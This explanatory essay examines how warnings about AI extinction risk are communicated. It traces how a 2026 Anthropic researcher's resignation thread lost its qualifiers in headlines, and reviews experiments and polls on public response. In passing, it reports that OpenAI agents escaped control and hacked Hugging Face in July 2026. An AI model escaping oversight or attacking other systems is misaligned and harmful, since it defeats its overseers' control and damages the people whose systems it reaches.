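The press had treated *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* as opposites. In November 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published a joint essay in which writers from both groups listed what they agreed on. They wrote that AI would remain a normal technology until there was "strong AGI", meaning AI far more capable and general than anything then available, but that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive that decade, that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that nobody had solved the alignment problem.

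The two groups agreed on more practical questions than their reputations would suggest. Both wanted to keep AI away from important decisions and critical systems, to have more transparency and auditing at AI companies, and to give governments enough expertise to follow what the companies were doing. Both also thought that it was generally good for AI to spread through the economy, and that a secret intelligence explosion inside one company would be bad. They still disagreed about how likely such an explosion was and how quickly AI would change the world. Those disagreements matter much more for deciding whether to stop AI research than for deciding whether to audit a company.

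The joint essay doesn't seem to have changed how the press described either group. About two months after it appeared, headlines on the AI Futures Project's new forecasts were still about a delayed apocalypse. Agreement between supposed enemies might have made a decent story, but the essay offered no date, death toll or anyone to blame. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but no readership figures for the joint essay appear to be public.

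## One case followed through: the September 2026 resignation thread

On the evening of 8 September 2026, American time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. His exact words, many of the retellings and the view counts are public, so anyone can check which of his qualifiers were repeated.

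### What the seven posts said

In order, Coxon wrote that:

1. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company was acting responsibly. They were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".
2. AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources, and progress was not slowing down.
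3. "The people building AI" sincerely think that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was no marketing stunt, since many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. No other human activity is as dangerous.
4. Many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the stakes to heart. People at Anthropic had, but they expected nobody else to act responsibly and so felt that they had to get there first.
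5. No private company should take such a gamble. Anyone who rushes to solve alignment should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better course.
6. Coordination was possible. The attack on Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's escaped agents hacked in July, had made agreements between American companies more feasible. But the world didn't seem on track to prevent a global race, and that might take costly steps such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.
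7. Researchers at AI companies should think about what the next few years will feel like, and consider calling for different conditions instead of keeping their heads down.

The sentence most people quoted, from the third post, is weaker than it seems. Coxon was reporting what other people believe. "Could" means that extinction is possible, but doesn't indicate how likely it is. "The end of the decade" may mean the end of 2029 or the end of 2030. "The people building AI" might mean nearly all the staff or only the ones Coxon talked to. He clearly shares the fear, but he doesn't give his own probability in the thread. He also hedges in the sixth post, where he says that a temporary ban may be necessary but doesn't call for one.

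Coxon supplied some of the missing qualifiers three days later. According to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026), he told the celebrity news show *TMZ Live* that there is a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't bring things under control. If the risk were the same every year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%. By the day he spoke to TMZ, the first post already had about nine tenths of its mid-month views, so most of its audience had seen it before he gave a number.

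TMZ reports the probability, the period and the condition correctly in its article, but promises in the headline to reveal "when". Coxon had given the chance of extinction over a ten-year period, not a date.

### How the wording changed

Forlini's (2026) *Fortune* commentary is headlined *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* on the page. When someone shares the link on social media, the title becomes *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, without the date, so two people arguing about the article could have seen different claims. Both versions keep "could", but they turn a belief that Coxon attributed to AI's builders into a claim of his own.

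Other writers changed the original statements more. In the *Fortune* newsletter *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) reports that Coxon believes "AI is dooming us all", but quotes his actual sentence soon afterwards. The news site Zeteo added urgency in the full headline of *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which has nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon". One of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know what probability he put on literal extinction.

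The men's lifestyle site BroBible came closest to the original. Its headline begins *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears* (Italiano, 2026) and continues with the claim that the labs believe AI can "kill us all" by 2030. This preserves the attribution to the labs, but "top" is an overstatement for someone who had been at Anthropic for a few months at most.

Two of the best-known rebuttals denied a claim the thread hadn't made. Marcus's rebuttal, written after Coxon's interview with the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper, was titled "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) described Coxon as fearing a technology with "a good chance" of killing everyone in the next few years.

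| Text | Who believes it | How likely | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, third post | The people building AI | "could" | "by the end of the decade" |
| Italiano, headline | The labs | "can" | "by 2030" |
| Forlini, headline on the page | Coxon | "could" | "by 2030" |
| Forlini, title of shared link | Coxon | "could" | – |
| Zeteo, headline | Nine AI experts | "could" | "very soon" |
| Garfinkle, opening | Coxon | "is dooming" | – |
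| Marcus, claim denied in title | – | "is going to" | "by 2030" |
| Tenbarge, claim denied in title | – | "will" | – |

Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can agree with both rebuttal titles, because they also expect humanity to survive. In the article itself, Marcus acknowledges that Coxon told Cooper the human species "might" not be here in five years. He argues that even this is far-fetched, since nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligence would kill every last human. But people who saw only the title would think Coxon had predicted the end of the world. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, similarly describes Coxon as suggesting that humanity is on a "collision course" with extinction.

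"By 2030" is itself an interpretation. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, also used the date in its headline, but the blogger told readers that this was a personal reading of "the end of the decade".

The hedged policy proposal fared worst, appearing in none of these headlines. Forlini's main complaint is that Coxon doesn't say what anyone should do, and the article states that he suggests no new legislation. Coxon's sixth post did raise the possibility of a temporary ban, but in one clause and without details about who would impose it or for how long.

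*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the morning after the thread, was more careful than most. It warned readers that Coxon's argument was more specific than the usual summary. He had called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, not fake. Some later retellings lost this distinction. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) summarizes the argument as company leaders "not doing anything about it".

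Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to the thread with a post that also had plenty of qualifiers. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that his personal estimate of the chance was above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Even Stanciuc, who rightly calls the number a personal estimate, drops "clearly" and reports that the company is not on a path to finding a plan. The summary at the top of *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), an otherwise careful blog post, changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts Hubinger's ten years to about four and makes his estimate sound far more alarming.

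### Why it reached so many people

Forlini reports that Coxon's first post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September. Lichtenberg compares it with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post had reached 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's.

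Most of those views were of the first post, which doesn't mention extinction. On 10 September the third post, with the line about killing us all, had 24.1 million views, roughly a sixth as many as the first. Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million, and X displayed part of Coxon's third post below it. More people may have seen that line below Hubinger's reply than in the thread itself, although X counts views, not people.

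Paddo attributes the whole difference to replies like Hubinger's. The company had met earlier resignations with silence, but this time current employees agreed in public. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". His colleague Anna Wang, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that the fear was common among her peers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves start to voice it when they see others doing so. The timing fits paddo's explanation, because Hubinger replied only 83 minutes after the thread appeared. But he and the others may have replied partly because the thread was already spreading.

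People may also have been more frightened than before. Forlini points to the Hugging Face attack, which gave the public a concrete example of AI going rogue, and to worries about jobs and data centres. Looking back on the year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien note that outsiders learned only in August that the incident was much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. Sharma had resigned months before any of this. But the July statement signed by AI company staff also came after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Lichtenberg doesn't think it had an effect like Coxon's. Anxiety about the attack can't have been enough by itself, unless the August revelations made the difference.

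Publicity helped too. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy quoted the post within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Coxon then gave several interviews. All this probably gave the thread a strong start, but newspaper exclusives are too common to explain 169 million views on their own.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on politics. The Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can support without seeming extreme, had widened to include AI catastrophe. This could explain why the story stayed in the news, but politicians responded after the thread had gone viral, so their statements can't have started its spread.

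Forlini also credits Coxon's "authoritative confidence". This is plausible, since research on brands suggests that people engage more with confident posts. But Sharma's statement that "the world is in peril" was also confident, and it got only about 1 million views. Coxon's personal sacrifice may have mattered more than his tone. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon told Axios he had quit two months before his stock options would have vested. This made it harder to accuse him of talking up the company's value for his own profit.

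One case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Coxon's thread differed from the earlier posts in staff support, timing, press coverage and politics, and three resignations are too few to isolate the effect of each difference. X had also adopted a newer ranking system since Leike resigned. Small differences in reposting multiply as a post spreads, so a 28-fold gap in views may not require a very large cause. X could narrow down the explanations by publishing how viewers reached the thread. If most of them came through Hubinger and his colleagues, paddo's explanation would look much stronger. A huge audience in the first hour would point to the *Journal* story or the thread's wording.

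### What the critics said

Critics first challenged Coxon's experience. Osterhout reports that the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Tenbarge also puts Coxon's time in the job at about six weeks, or at most a few months. According to paddo, Coxon joined in July 2026 and stayed for four months, which is impossible because he left in early September.

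According to Marcus, Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, mostly at OpenAI. Marcus blames some of the false figures on an inaccurate AI-generated profile. The thread's first post is therefore accurate, but someone could easily read it as saying that Coxon worked at Anthropic for a long time. His short stay there weakens his testimony about what Anthropic's staff believe, though this matters less now that several of them have confirmed what he said.

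Others saw a political operation. One thread called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence, and Marcus defended him against it despite considering him a doomer. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) makes a better-argued accusation, that Coxon belonged to an organised network of people worried about AI before he joined either company and that the network helped him time his exit for maximum publicity. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, also sees an apparent "coordinated effort" and cites the *Journal* story.

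Some coordination clearly took place, since a newspaper can't publish an exclusive about a resignation without hearing of it beforehand. paddo compares it to an ordinary press embargo and notes that AI companies coordinate their own announcements too. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about the history, though, Coxon had that fear before he saw anything from the inside. It would then be wrong to describe him as a programmer who saw something terrible at work and changed his mind, and his fear would be weaker evidence of danger. But his claim about what his colleagues believe doesn't depend on when he began to worry.

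The complaint that the thread was vague is harder to answer. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and asked for specific instances of negligence that someone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini broadly agrees, and would have liked emails, screenshots or the names of leaders who should resign. But Forlini also thinks a thread without such details may make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they won't feel they have to prove a case.

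Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the danger is vaguely defined. He treats risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The exposure is clear enough, because it includes everyone alive and everyone who might live later, but the hazard is just "AI", which could mean almost anything. The phrase in his title comes from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, and Benthall asks what outcome could be similarly bad to extinction. The extinction questions in AI Impacts' surveys have the same problem.

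The critics are right that nobody could investigate a company on the basis of this thread. But its central claim was about what people in the industry believe. The obvious evidence for that is their own testimony, and they gave it within hours. The business professor Scott Galloway had accused those warning about AI of catastrophising and techno-narcissism, and TMZ reports that Coxon called this criticism fair.

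### Amodei's reply and the politicians' response

Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, he had published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he shares Coxon's worries about AI that improves itself and about the Hugging Face attack. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him on the "need to slow down", and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for slowing AI development to reduce risks* presents the essay as a call for slower development. Neither headline includes the essay's qualification, quoted by paddo, that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

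The two men agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Amodei also told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, which would also make disaster much more likely. In his fourth post, Coxon had described this argument as the reason people at Anthropic keep building. 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) reports that Coxon replied to it in a question-and-answer session on X on 15 September, saying that even if the race is inevitable, that is no reason to take part. He said Anthropic had largely started the recent race towards self-improving AI because its leaders thought it was coming anyway, and that they distrusted both the Chinese and US governments too much to believe in negotiation.

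Headlines about Amodei agreeing with his former employee are therefore true but incomplete. People who agree on the size of a risk can still favor opposite policies, and Coxon resigned because of the disagreement over policy.

Politicians responded quickly. Lichtenberg reports that by 10 September the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development before the thread appeared, though the thread may have helped the bill get attention.

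The companies also acted. By 14 September, according to Garfinkle, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. None of these statements created a new law, and nobody can say how many of them would have been made anyway after such an alarming summer.

### Whether nuance was lost

In the third post, Coxon accuses AI executives and senior researchers of softening their fears for the press. The accusation is only partly fair. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Amodei had publicly given a probability of his own. But companies also make bland statements. In its official response to the thread, Anthropic told CBS that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That may well be true, but readers couldn't tell from it that the company's head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction within ten years above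 10%.

Softening a claim also removes its qualifiers. A researcher who privately believes there is a 10% chance of extinction but tells a reporter that AI "raises serious questions" has left out the probability, the outcome and the time horizon. The thread and the replies were plainer than what the public usually hears.

Hubinger's post is the best evidence that a nuanced position can reach a large audience. He gives a probability and a time horizon, says whose estimate it is, and is fair to his employer. The post still drew about 40 million views, more than six times as many as Leike's resignation. But it was also short, opened with a startling admission, and was a reply to the most talked-about thread of the week, so a careful post by an unknown researcher on an ordinary day would probably do far worse.

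The 2030 date deserved more caution than it got. It was one of the least supported parts of the claim, yet headline writers kept repeating it. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's account, but his own estimate runs to 2036, as does the one Coxon gave TMZ. Anna Wang and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, both confirmed the fear without giving a date. Even Hubinger's estimate suggests that humanity will probably still be here in 2031, and if it is, some people will remember the thread as a failed prophecy.

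It is also unclear how many people share the belief. Turner wrote that "many" researchers do, which is more cautious than Coxon's "the people building AI". Staff who agreed with Coxon had an obvious reason to reply, while those who thought he was exaggerating may have preferred not to argue with a frightened public. An anonymous survey in which employees at the leading companies gave a probability and a date would be much better evidence than a few replies on X.

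## What warnings and stated uncertainty do to an audience

Four weeks after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies to the editorial and quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors were claiming that people who hear about extinction will neglect the harm AI already does.

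### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

In July 2023, Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested in the magazine *Noema* that if everyone starts discussing extinction, less attention is left for everything else. People and institutions have limited attention, they wrote, and take cues from one another about where to direct it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

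Attention is limited, but that doesn't show whether attention to extinction is taken from other AI problems, such as biased hiring software, or from unrelated topics, such as sport. News about one danger of AI might also make people more curious about the others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes roughly this view, although it accepts that anyone dividing a fixed budget has to choose.

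*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms into premises and a conclusion, and questions each step. For example, critics say that extinction talk has driven hype and investment, but the paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that more investment wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. It accepts that extinction talk could distract people if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't exist and openly belittles existing problems.

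### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

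Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
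| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 were clearly different from zero. All three are increases, so extinction headlines made people take existential harm somewhat more seriously and, if anything, immediate harm too.

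The exception is the drop of 0.42, which the distraction argument predicts and which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). But the drop did not reappear in the larger third study. Its published figures imply a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop that large is unlikely.

The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper makes a stronger claim than its results section, where they write only that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi adds that people are "much more worried" about present risks. Participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm but about equal in impact, and thinking a harm less likely isn't quite the same as worrying about it less.

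A bigger weakness is that the survey named the immediate harms. Asking people about biased algorithms reminds them of the problem, while the distraction argument concerns what people think about unprompted. The participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from months of news coverage.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments included no legislators, funders or editors as such, the people whose attention many critics worry about. The paper adds that the result therefore does not show how institutions set their agendas and spend their money.

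Researchers can't run a randomised trial on governments, but what governments and funders did after the 2023 warnings gives some clues about whether the warnings drew attention away from AI's other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, five months after the extinction statement, dealt with fraud, discrimination, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But three of the four sessions on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November were about subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling the other issues.

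These examples can't show what would have happened without the warnings, but they make it hard to believe that present harms were neglected wholesale. Extinction appeared in just under 3% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues counted across 27 countries, so editors can't have dropped much other news to cover it.

### Trials of warning messages

Campaigners want to know whether talk of extinction persuades people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it is not very effective at this. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting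 a representative. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

A forced choice like this ranks the themes, so one has to come last even if all 18 messages would prompt people to contact their representatives, and the test didn't record whether anyone took action. Three messages are also very few for a theme. One odd line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and a badly chosen sentence could have done the same to existential risk. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the body of the paper it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

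Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy, campaigning and policy organisations, and they want governments to reduce catastrophic risks. They argue that campaigns should start with everyday harms, so the test supports their strategy. They explain the ranking by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. The claim about death is particularly doubtful, because in 2022 a project involving 21 laboratories failed to reproduce a classic experiment behind it.

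They also point out that few people had ever searched Google for "AI extinction", while news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a surge of searches about AI suicide and AI regulation. But their search data end in September 2025, a year before Coxon's resignation thread. The thread's 169 million views make it hard to argue that the public finds the subject too distressing to read about, though they don't prove that the thread mobilised anyone.

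The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, has tested how real news items affect people. In *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication*, Georgiadis (2023) asked 500 American and Dutch adults to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after they read an article or watched a video. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

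The Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans in April 2023. Its *AI x-risk in the news* reports that concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on the item. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for AI development to be shut down, raised readers' average estimate of extinction by 11 percentage points, the most of the seven items. Another *Time* article, co-written by the Observatory's director, raised it by about 4 points. The gap may mean that blunt warnings work better, or it may be due to chance, since only 50 people read each item.

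Neither test had a control group. People who answer a question, read an alarming article and immediately get the same question again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see. The same applies to the Harvard talk that Soares gave on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Kestin studied it with identical surveys before and after.

The median estimate at Harvard rose from 50% to 70%, but much of that jump comes from the answer options, which were ranges, so a small shift in answers could move the median from one range to the next. The average rose by only six points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Among those who had heard little about the subject, 60% gave a higher estimate afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. People also became more confident in their answers after an hour of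 argument about an uncertain subject.

Noah Wilson, an advocate who wants a mass movement for AI safety, reports that 79% of participants in a pilot study said they were more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks. The participants were judging their own change of mind, which further weakens the result.

Counterarguments seem to change how people respond to arguments for AI risk. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people in which arguments for AI risk alone raised the average risk estimate by only 1.3%. When counterarguments were included, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. If the summary is accurate, the same reader could become more worried after a one-sided article but less worried after a debate.

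Warnings therefore tend to raise people's estimates of the risk, at least for a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi's study is the only one of these with a proper control group and no campaign behind it, and it found modest effects. None of the studies compared a warning with the same warning stripped of its probability, condition or date, so they don't show how losing a qualifier affects an audience.

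### What the polls measured before and after September 2026

Pollsters get very different results depending on how they ask about extinction. The figures below come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026, reporting a YouGov poll for Yahoo News), YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

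| Poll | Question to Americans | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, March 2026 | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
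| Observatory, 2026 | Which three events could most probably cause human extinction within 100 years? | 34% named AI |

People's answers to a question about concern reflect both how likely they think something is and how bad they think it would be, so someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can sensibly be very concerned about it. Quinnipiac's question is also easy to say yes to, because "could potentially threaten" covers almost any danger.

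"Somewhat likely" is vague too. In the Observatory's first test, people estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 13.5% on average before they read anything. They weren't the people in the Yahoo poll, and they answered almost three years earlier, but their estimates suggest that many people who call extinction "somewhat likely" would put the chance well below 50%.

Reports on polls can also lose qualifiers. Three articles from mid-September 2026 probably describe the same poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents as seeing a "moderate risk". Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) the same day, and Landymore's (2026) *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, on a Politico poll, appeared two days later. In April, when YouGov let people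 choose any number of feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared".

Only a few pollsters have repeated a question, and their results point to a gradual change over years. The Observatory has asked its open question five times, and the share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, after what it calls the "rogue AI summer". It questioned only about 300 people recruited online and warns that the 34% doesn't mean much by itself. But a ten-point rise in under a year is too large to be due to chance.

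YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. If the gap keeps widening, people may begin to treat a view on extinction as a sign of party loyalty, which would make careful positions even harder to explain.

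Quinnipiac also asked in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. The July hacking incident and the resignation thread both came between the polls, so neither seems to have changed people's general view of AI much.

People can be concerned about extinction from AI without making it a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Many Americans also see other threats as likely causes of extinction. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where respondents could pick up to three causes, 55% chose nuclear war and 34% chose climate change.

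People can agree with the 2023 CAIS statement that extinction risk from AI should be "a global priority" without ranking it against other problems. In July 2023, 70% of voters agreed with the statement in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, while Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports 59% agreement. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, and many of them mentioned climate change.

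More people support regulation than fear extinction, and support was already high before September 2026. In YouGov's April poll, 75% wanted AI more regulated. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% favoured strict regulation in August, while 25% wanted as little as possible. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

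People have many reasons for wanting AI regulation. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Campaigners therefore read too much into support for regulation when they present it as evidence that the public fears extinction.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, reported that just under two-thirds of Americans supported pausing immediately until developers prove AI safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. Many people who say yes to a pause probably want something milder. Opposition to superintelligence itself is more common. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How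 US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building it.

### When speakers admit doubt

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces an audience's trust, as researchers who speak in public often fear. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read figures on subjects such as unemployment and the number of tigers in India, some of them with a statement of how uncertain the figure was. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but reduced their trust in it only slightly. Vague wording, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, reduced trust more.

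Candour can increase trust, though it sometimes makes a message less persuasive. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a Covid vaccine. Clear statements of its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more inclined to trust the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust. A scientist who openly states the doubts about AI risk may likewise persuade fewer people at first but be more credible later.

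Overconfidence can also reduce trust in a speaker later. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) ran survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans about forecasts of Covid deaths. They found that downplaying uncertainty could raise support for using the forecasts in the short term, but later reversals could cancel this gain or reduce trust in science. Forecasters who predict a year for superintelligence face the same risk, since their dates have already moved back and forth several times.

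### Doubt about a number and disagreement among experts

The reassuring results mostly concern a single source that is unsure of a quantity, but doubt about AI comes mainly from disagreement among experts.

Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed 48 experimental studies and found that the effect on audiences depends on the kind of uncertainty. They identified four kinds: gaps in knowledge, technical uncertainty expressed as error ranges and probabilities, the general provisional nature of science, and disagreement among scientists. Technical uncertainty tended to have positive effects or none, while disagreement tended to have negative ones, such as lower belief in the science. The other two kinds had mixed effects.

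Even a little disagreement among experts can reduce support for action. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that Americans who heard of modest scientific dissent were less supportive of environmental policy. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) found that some people attribute expert disagreement to bias or incompetence, and others to the complexity of the subject. People have more reason to keep listening if they blame the subject than if they blame the experts, all of whom they may then ignore.

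Hearing that scientists disagree may not change people's beliefs much, however, because hearing that they agree has little effect. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments in which people learned that scientists agree about subjects such as climate change or genetically modified food. The message clearly changed how much agreement people perceived, but it changed their own beliefs only slightly.

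The disagreement about AI is extreme by the standards of these studies, since a range covering the whole field's estimates would run from zero to near certainty. Hinton's 10 to 20% is a personal estimate, but it looks like the margin of error around an unemployment figure. People may trust it as they would an official statistic, then lose that trust when another expert says 0%.

Chatbots can't settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question on extinction or similar disempowerment. Anyone who asks a chatbot which expert to believe may get a single tidy number, but the models learned from the same human argument, so their answers are not independent evidence.

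Two findings seem likely to carry over to AI. People can probably take in a range without losing much trust in whoever gives it, and a precise statement of doubt should do less harm than a vague one. The findings on long-term trust are less certain to apply, because health authorities start with some goodwill. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so when one of them admits doubt, many people may assume it is another sales tactic.

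## How nuclear winter, nanotechnology and asteroid warnings were communicated

Scientists had to warn the public about very large, very uncertain harms long before the debate about AI risk. Three of these warnings, about nuclear winter, self-replicating machines and an asteroid, are well documented, including what the scientists claimed, what people heard and what happened next.

### Nuclear winter

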